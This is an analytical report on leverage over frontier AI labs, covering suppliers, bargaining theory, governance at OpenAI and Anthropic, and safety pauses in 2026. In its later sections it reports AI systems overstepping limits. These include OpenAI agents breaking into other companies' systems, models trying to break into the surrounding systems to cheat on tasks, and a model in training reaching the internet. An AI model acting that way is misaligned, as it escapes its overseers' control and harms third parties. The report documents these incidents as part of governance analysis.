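# Who shapes decisions about frontier AI: labs, chip and cloud suppliers, governments, customers, investors and standards bodies

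## What decisions are at issue, and what counts as leverage?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Labs need specialised chips, data centres, money, customers and permission from the states in which they operate, and they depend on other organisations for most of these. Those organisations can sometimes change whether and how a lab trains a model, who may use the model and for what, and which technical norms the lab follows. A technical norm is a shared rule or practice for building, testing or describing models, whether a standards body wrote it or it grew out of common use.

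An outsider's influence depends heavily on the decision. A chip maker can strongly affect the size of a training run but has very little say in whether a bank may use the finished model to screen loan applications.

### From chip order to customer

Follow one model through a lab and seven decisions come up.

1. Buying compute. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, which labs use to train and run models. A lab usually orders it well before it needs it.
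2. Starting pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Someone has to settle how big the run will be, what data go in and when it starts.
3. Internal deployment, meaning the lab's use of the model for its own work, including research on the next model. This can happen whether or not the lab ever releases the model, and outsiders may not know about it.
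4. Public release. The lab can sell access while keeping the trained parameters to itself, or it can publish them. A model with published parameters is an open-weight model: anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the lab cannot take it back.
5. Choosing who gets access: the general public, paying businesses, a short list of vetted organisations, customers in some countries and not in others.
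6. Setting permitted uses, through terms of service, individual contracts and the requests that the lab trains the model to refuse.
7. Choosing tests. The lab picks which dangerous capabilities to look for, who does the looking, and what result would change its plans. Labs put part of the answer in a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Two government bodies also test frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no power to block a model.

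Real projects don't follow the list in strict order. Labs test during training and again before release, and they can tighten or loosen permitted uses for as long as they control the model. But they order compute early, and the orders are large. Reuters, in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), reported from a copy of Anthropic's confidential share-sale filing that the company's long-term compute commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, about ninety times its 2025 revenue. Anyone who wants a say in how large the next models are needs influence around the time a lab signs contracts like these, while someone who only cares about who uses the model can wait.

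### Six groups, with overlaps

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the ties between about 9,700 organisations, from chip designers to end users, using more than 13,000 public documents. Six groups are enough to analyse the seven decisions above.

Frontier labs are one of six groups that shape decisions about frontier AI. Among chip and cloud suppliers, Nvidia designs chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of them. Governments make law, license exports and run tests. Customers range from individuals to large deployers, organisations such as ministries, banks and software companies that buy or build on frontier models at scale. Investors include venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds. Standards bodies write technical standards, some of which carry legal weight. In the EU,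 a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary differently in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They leave regulators off their list of participants in AI supply chains because they see regulators as outside the chain and as having done little so far to shape it. But governments also buy AI systems, as Cen and colleagues point out, and a ministry with a large contract is clearly a participant.

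The groups are roles, and one organisation can hold several. Amazon and Google, the clearest cases, both invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and compete with it. Google is also the parent of a frontier lab. According to Reuters, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $2.16 billion, came through the two companies' cloud marketplaces, and Anthropic paid the platforms roughly $351 million in distribution fees. Microsoft holds much the same combination of roles. Fortune (2026) listed it among Anthropic's backers, along with Nvidia. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) said that Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic, resells Claude and competes with the company.

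Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its reliance on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and hurt its access to compute. But a supplier that owns part of Anthropic would reduce the value of its own shares by withholding chips, so its threat to do so is less believable than one from a supplier with no stake.

### Four kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by giving, withholding or attaching conditions to something that party needs. People use the word for at least four things.

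A veto is the power to stop a decision without anyone else's agreement. A chief executive who can refuse to release a model has a veto, and so does a government official who can lawfully forbid a shipment of chips.

Attaching a condition means agreeing to something only if the lab accepts certain terms. An investor might put in money only if the lab changes its corporate structure, or a ministry might sign only if the lab accepts certain uses. The lab can always decline, so a party's leverage depends on how much its refusal would matter to the lab.

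A supplier that controls an input has a veto only if the lab has no alternative. If a cloud company refuses to rent servers to a lab and three others have servers free, the lab loses some weeks and perhaps some money, but the training run goes ahead. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that any one of them can hold up everything downstream. Whether chips or clouds are chokepoints is a factual question about what alternatives labs have.

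Influence over good practice works without any refusal. Once most labs run a particular test for biological-weapons knowledge, a lab that skips it is expected to explain why, and the test's designers have shaped that lab's conduct without ever dealing with it. The political economist Susan Strange called this kind of influence structural power, meaning the capacity to shape the framework in which others act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies her idea to AI and counts control over standards, finance, cloud platforms and supply chains among the sources of this power. Control over standards is the hardest of the four to observe, because there is often no recorded demand and nobody who gave way.

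### Power as dependence

Withholding something can work on one lab and fail on another. The standard explanation in sociology comes from *Power-Dependence Relations*, in which Emerson (1962) argues that power belongs to a relation between two parties and rests on what each needs from the other. He thought it a mistake to ask who "has" power, since X may dominate Y and still defer to Z.

He defined dependence by two variables. A depends on B more, the more A wants something that B can provide, and less, the more easily A can get it elsewhere (counting what it would cost to switch). He then set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A:

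$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}, \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

There are two equations because dependence normally runs both ways. A lab needs its cloud supplier, and the supplier needs the lab's payments. If they depend on each other equally, neither dominates, but Emerson noted that each can still influence the other a great deal.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much it wants compute. Hindustan Times put its spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which was its largest expense and more than half of its $16.3 billion revenue for the period. Its dependence on customers is more spread out. Financial Express, in *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), reported that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months and that none exceeded 10%. By Emerson's reasoning, each of those customers should have less power over Anthropic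 than a compute supplier does, at least if other buyers are waiting for the capacity a departing customer would free up.

Emerson's scheme also implies four ways for the weaker party to reduce the imbalance, and each has a counterpart for a lab facing a strong supplier. The lab can lower its need for what the supplier sells, for instance by finding ways to train with fewer chips. It can find other suppliers, as Anthropic did when it signed a cloud deal with Microsoft in November 2025 while already dependent on Amazon and Google. It can make the supplier value the relationship more, and selling the supplier shares plausibly does this, whether or not that was the purpose. Or it can deny the supplier its alternatives by joining with the supplier's other customers to bargain as one, which is how Emerson understood trade unions. Labs that bargained together could expect trouble under competition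 law.

He uses an example about children to illustrate how third parties matter. Two children are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. A third moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know only the first. Over time, the first child starts to dominate the second because the first now has someone else to play with. The second has done nothing different, and none of the three needs to understand what has happened.

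### Bargaining with an outside option

Economists can quantify this. An outside option is the best result a party can get by walking away from a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect from bargaining. He measured each person's gain relative to the outcome without cooperation, which Roth (1977) calls the status quo in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. Nash imposed a few requirements on any reasonable solution. The two should not settle for a deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, their gains should be equal. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the deal. He proved that only the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains meets these requirements. When both sides measure their gains in money and can pay each other, they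 receive equal money profits.

Suppose that a lab and a chip supplier can make a deal worth 100 between them. The lab could get 60 elsewhere and the supplier 20. Together they would have 80 without the deal, so the deal creates 20. If the lab's share is $x$, the product of the gains is

$$(x - 60)\,(100 - x - 20) = (x - 60)(80 - x),$$

which is largest at $x = 70$. Each side gains 10 over its outside option, so the lab gets 70 and the supplier 30.

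Now suppose the lab's outside option falls to 20, perhaps because a rival supplier has sold out or a government has barred the lab from buying the alternative chips. The deal now creates 60, each side gains 30, and the split is 50 and 50. The supplier gets 20 more, though it need not have made a threat or even noticed the change. Conversely, a government that opened a public data centre to labs would improve their outside option, which would weaken private suppliers without regulating them.

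In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) challenged this treatment of outside options. They argued that an outside option should affect the final deal only if the party holding it would otherwise leave, and in their experiment this prediction performed well against the conventional one. With the same numbers, their rule starts from an even split of the 100. If the lab can get 60 elsewhere, it will not accept 50, so the supplier has to give it 60 and keeps 40. If the lab can get only 20 elsewhere, neither side would leave over an even split, so each gets 50.

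| Lab's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Equal gains over outside options | Options count only if a party would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | Lab 70, supplier 30 | Lab 60, supplier 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Lab 50, supplier 50 | Lab 50, supplier 50 |

Under both rules, the lab gets worse terms when its alternative gets worse. The rules differ on alternatives that a party would never use. Under Nash's rule, even a poor second supplier improves the lab's terms a little, while under the other rule it makes no difference unless the lab would actually switch to it.

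Real bargainers also seem to press their advantage less than either calculation allows. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, sometimes gave one person a fallback worth more than half the total, which is the lab's position in the first row of the table. The subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. Companies with lawyers and billions at stake may not show the same restraint.

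Governments fit Nash's 1950 bargaining model worst. It assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, but a state plainly can. Nash extended the theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In AI, the simplest case is a state that deliberately worsens a lab's outside option before negotiating.

### Four tests

The theory suggests asking four questions about any party that supposedly has leverage over a lab: whether it can act alone, how fast it can act, what it would lose by acting, and whether it has ever done so.

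A party that can block a decision alone has a veto. A shareholder who needs a majority, or a regulator who needs a court order, has weaker leverage. Speed matters because the chance to influence a decision passes. A statute that takes three years to enact will not affect a training run that starts next month, whereas the US Commerce Department can quickly send an is-informed letter, which tells one named company that it needs a licence for specified exports. It also matters how much a party would lose by acting. As Binmore and colleagues explained, a party that would lose too much by walking away will probably stay, and the other side can usually work that out.

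A cloud company that controls the servers a lab uses could stop a training run by cutting the lab off, but if the two have a long contract, the lab could sue. The company could act within hours if it ignored the contract, while waiting for the contract to end would take much longer. It would also lose the rent, its fees from reselling the lab's models and, if it owns shares in the lab, part of their value. This leverage is real but expensive, and we would need to look at past cases to learn whether any cloud company has accepted these losses.

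### Formal authority and observed influence

The first and last questions often have different answers. An official may never use a clear legal power to stop something. A tester may get a lab to change its plans without having any legal power.

Emerson's account of authority explains part of the gap. He treated authority as power that a group has approved within limits. His example is a university dean, who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Legal powers over AI have similar limits. An agency with authority over chip exports may lose the support of courts, legislators and industry if it tries to use that authority to decide what a chatbot may say.

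Influence without authority is also common. Hopkins and colleagues separate power from legitimacy for this reason, and note that large enterprise users can have notable influence over model and infrastructure providers. A bank, for example, has no legal right to a say in how a lab trains its models, but the lab may take the bank's views into account because it wants the bank's business.

Supply relationships alone can also mislead. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit in supplying goods and services. TSMC ranked highest and the United States lowest, with its federal agencies and military also near the bottom. The ranking left out regulation, so it counted the American state only as a customer. It is a sensible description of who supplies whom, but it would be a badly wrong guide to who could stop a shipment of chips.

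Observed influence is also imperfect evidence of power, because it is hard to establish what someone would have done otherwise. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* adopts the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. If a government asks a lab to delay a model that the lab had already decided to delay, the delay is not evidence of the government's power. Emerson likewise wrote that power becomes visible only when a demand goes against the other party's wishes.

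The opposite error, overlooking leverage that an actor has, is just as easy to make. A lab that expects a refusal may drop a plan before anyone refuses. It might, for example, leave a country off its launch list because its lawyers expect a ban there. That country's government would then fail the fourth test because it never issued an order, even though it changed the lab's decision. A record of non-use is therefore weak evidence that an actor lacks leverage, and it is weakest where the lab could foresee the refusal.

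## Who has the final say inside a frontier lab?

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and can fire the chief executive. A board that wanted to stop a training run could order the chief executive to stop it and replace him if he refused. The final say therefore depends largely on who chooses the directors, and five of the best-known labs have quite different rules for choosing them.

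| Lab | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | A trust picks three, shareholders pick three (the founders have 50.1% of the vote), and one seat needs both camps |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes |
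| Meta | Listed company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has most of the votes |

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance investors' interests against a stated wider purpose. This gives them legal protection when they make a safety decision that costs money. The public can't sue to force such a decision, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

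### Founders with a majority of votes

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab has no independent board that could overrule its parent. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more autonomous legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has therefore used its control at least once to stop an attempt to create a second authority over the technology.

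At Meta, shareholder proposals fail if Zuckerberg opposes them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company pushed back for years against activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject. Zuckerberg's votes could defeat the activists but not claims from outside the shareholders' meeting.

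SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The Straits Times noted that the offering concentrated power with Musk. There is no well-documented case of anyone inside the company overruling him on a model. A researcher at any of these three labs who objects to a release can appeal to a founder, or to an executive whom the founders' votes could ultimately remove.

### OpenAI in November 2023

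OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the nonprofit's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, the main investor, had no board seat or vote. The board had six directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four of them could dismiss him without anyone else's permission.

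On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). When staff asked what he had not been candid about, the board told them almost nothing.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return while the board looked for alternatives. One was a merger with Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected it, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The board then hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

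By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman in a new research group. OpenAI's staff responded with a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

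Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on. As concessions to the old board, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and neither he nor Brockman regained his seat at first.

### How far money explains the reversal

The New York Times concluded that AI now belonged to "the capitalists", and there is good reason to agree. TIME lists Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity among those who pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at more than $80 billion, so staff stood to lose money if the lab fell apart.

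But the investors had no vote. Microsoft could offer jobs, and it could have used the computing power it supplied as leverage. The strength of the job offer depended on how willing the staff were to accept it. If most of them had kept working under Shear, Microsoft would have gained two executives and the board would still have had a lab. The staff had an excellent alternative if no deal was reached, whereas the board had a very poor one once Amodei had turned the board down.

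Some employees signed to protect their equity, some out of loyalty to Altman, and many probably for both reasons, though the letter doesn't show how many had each motive. The board's silence made signing easier. The board did have grounds, which came out later in reporting that Transformer collected. Altman had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and Sutskever had reportedly listed some 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives. My guess is that the board might have kept some of the staff on its side if it had explained this on the Friday, but most employees stayed with Altman after the allegations became public, which is some evidence against that.

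Transformer found four safety and policy staff who appeared not to have signed the letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did call on the board to resign, however. All four had left OpenAI by the middle of May 2024. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future.

The investigators found a breakdown in trust but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Their conclusion does not settle whether the directors were right to remove him, since the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

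The OpenAI board's position was fairly similar to that of Emerson's dean, who has authority only while the faculty backs him. The board had full legal power, and nobody overturned it in court. The directors gave way because almost everyone who would have had to work under their decision refused to. They kept Altman out of his job for less than five days, and there is no sign that they stopped a model.

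### What two attorneys general required

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to release its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say because they supervise charities and their assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Under the new structure, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

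The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, set conditions for OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and even halt a release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

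Two state officials used charity law, without any AI statute, to change who controls OpenAI. They had this leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so they could not have used it on Meta or SpaceX.

The Foundation's independence in practice is less certain. When the new structure began, the Foundation's board and the company's had nearly the same members, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was an exception. Neither the committee nor OpenAI appears to have announced a case in which the committee halted a release against management's wishes. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a strict standard, under which a power to stop is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it.

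Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued over its shift from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, and the trial began in April 2026. Sam Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive that October.

### Anthropic's Trust after the listing

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, but they divided power differently. They set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main job is to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

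During the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought it could.

The case for Israel's answer is that the Trust can't fire the chief executive or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023. The October 2026 prospectus kept that limit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To remove Amodei, the trustees would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him, and those directors would then have to win a board vote. That would be slower than what OpenAI's board did and would leave time for objections.

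The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston said this "kinda" fulfilled Anthropic's promise of a Trust-elected majority. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Trust held a single Class T share that elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

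The Trust nominates the director for one of the four seats, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies as one because the Trust elects most of its board, so an executive can help decide who gets the deciding seat.

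The founders separately hold power through Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders direct that share by majority vote, so while all seven remain, four of them can decide how it votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, public investors' shares together carry 49.9%, so those investors can't outvote the founders even if they all agree.

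If the Trust's three directors want to dismiss Amodei and the three whom the founders elected want to keep him, the seventh director decides. The founders can't remove that director without the Trust, and the Trust can't do so without the committee. Neither side controls the board alone, so the Trust's position is weaker than "a majority of directors" suggests.

Shareholders can also override the Trust. People who helped design it wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this requires a supermajority, which grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to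 the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, a workforce that sided with management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, could vote to overrule the Trust as well as threaten to resign. Despite their large investments, Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no general voting rights.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share disappears and the directors begin to serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. He thinks its members are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees. Two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, have left, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee.

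The Trust is publicly known to have chosen directors, but there is no public case of it or those directors stopping a training run or release that the founders wanted. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University has said that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to HeadTopics. The founders and the Trust may have agreed so far, in which case the lack of conflict is weak evidence of who would win one.

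### What staff can do

Employees at most labs have no formal say over the board, but they are expensive to lose. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and thezvi puts its revenue over the previous twelve months at more than $6.6 million per employee. OpenAI's employees made full use of this leverage in their 2023 letter, when nearly all of them signed and anyone who left had a job waiting, but no later protest has had either advantage.

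People who resign one at a time have much less effect. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who left OpenAI in the first months of 2024, including two whom the company had reportedly fired. One who resigned was Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been struggling to get enough. OpenAI responded to the departures by closing the team and spreading its work across other groups. Leike moved to Anthropic. Resignations like his remove the people most likely to object, though they may strengthen a competitor those people trust more.

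Employees can also draw public attention. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted their statements, because the chief executives had other reasons to speak. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July, and the Associated Press reported that some critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' share offerings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed at the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

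Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had already signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to three former colleagues cited in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The petition asked the US government to pace AI development. Unlike with the 2023 letter, its signers did not threaten to walk out, so a lab could ignore it without losing its workforce.

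OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, documents that all three had worked on monitoring the company's models and that each had recently criticised it or warned about AI in public. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

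The three fired researchers published an open letter on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive email. In a statement the next day, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule.

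The effect on other staff may not depend on the answer. Employees who can't tell what is allowed have reason to be very cautious, and the three researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI endorsed both requests and said that it was finalising contracts with assessors, but it stood by the dismissals. When thezvi wrote about the three, he noted that people at OpenAI had not commented at all. In 2023, by contrast, nearly the whole company signed a letter within three days to bring back its chief executive.

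## When have labs held back training or release on their own?

Labs have delayed models over safety since at least 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Those decisions held back only releases, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training, which is much harder for outsiders to see.

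### How a safety framework is meant to work

A safety framework is supposed to set out in advance when a lab must hold back training or release. The lab sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must add specified safeguards before continuing, and a named person or committee decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

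OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. The Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level, and a model at Critical needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two abilities, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. One is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. The other is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

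OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the benchmark was contaminated, so it built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

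OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests that the government did not request the delay.

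The safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and stop Astra from attacking anyone unprompted. In tests with users trying to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

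Under the 2025 version of the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention either body or name the person who decided. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards, so the framework could hold Astra back only as far as people at OpenAI were willing to apply it.

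### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Labs can also rewrite their safety rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It assigns riskier models to stricter AI Safety Levels, and later versions left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

One of the policy's early promises had lapsed by May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define the fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before it trained a model that needed the third. Anthropic applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 at release because the model might help novices build biological weapons. By then the policy had general thresholds for the fourth level but no warning-sign tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and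 pointed to an October 2024 revision.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

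The usual defence of such exits is that a lab that stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful. RogerDearnaley put numbers on this in a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the chance of things going well is 80% when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% when any other lab does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic, even for people who think a 20% risk is terrible. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and every other lab can make the same argument with numbers that favour itself.

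### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Several of these decisions concern reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the lab rewards a model for good results on tasks.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (announced April) | Anthropic judged it too dangerous for the public | General release | February to June, by Amodei's account | Anthropic | Anyone could see the limited release, but not the original plan |
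| After the Hugging Face incident (August) | OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | No known outside check of the pause |
| Astra (August) | Possible Critical cyber capability | Parts of development, and release | Released 3 September | OpenAI, under its framework | Anyone could see the release date, but not the internal delays |
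| September incident | A model in training reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI | No known outside check of the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Planned public release | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI | Anyone could see that the rollout had stopped, but not the internal tests |
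| Anthropic's next model (November) | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic | No known outside check of the dates |
| Wait before research use (announced November) | Any new model that advances the frontier | Use of the model to make future models more capable | 14 days per model | Anthropic | No announced outside check |

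Mythos had the longest delay in the table. Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of organisations in April and withheld it from the public, though Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

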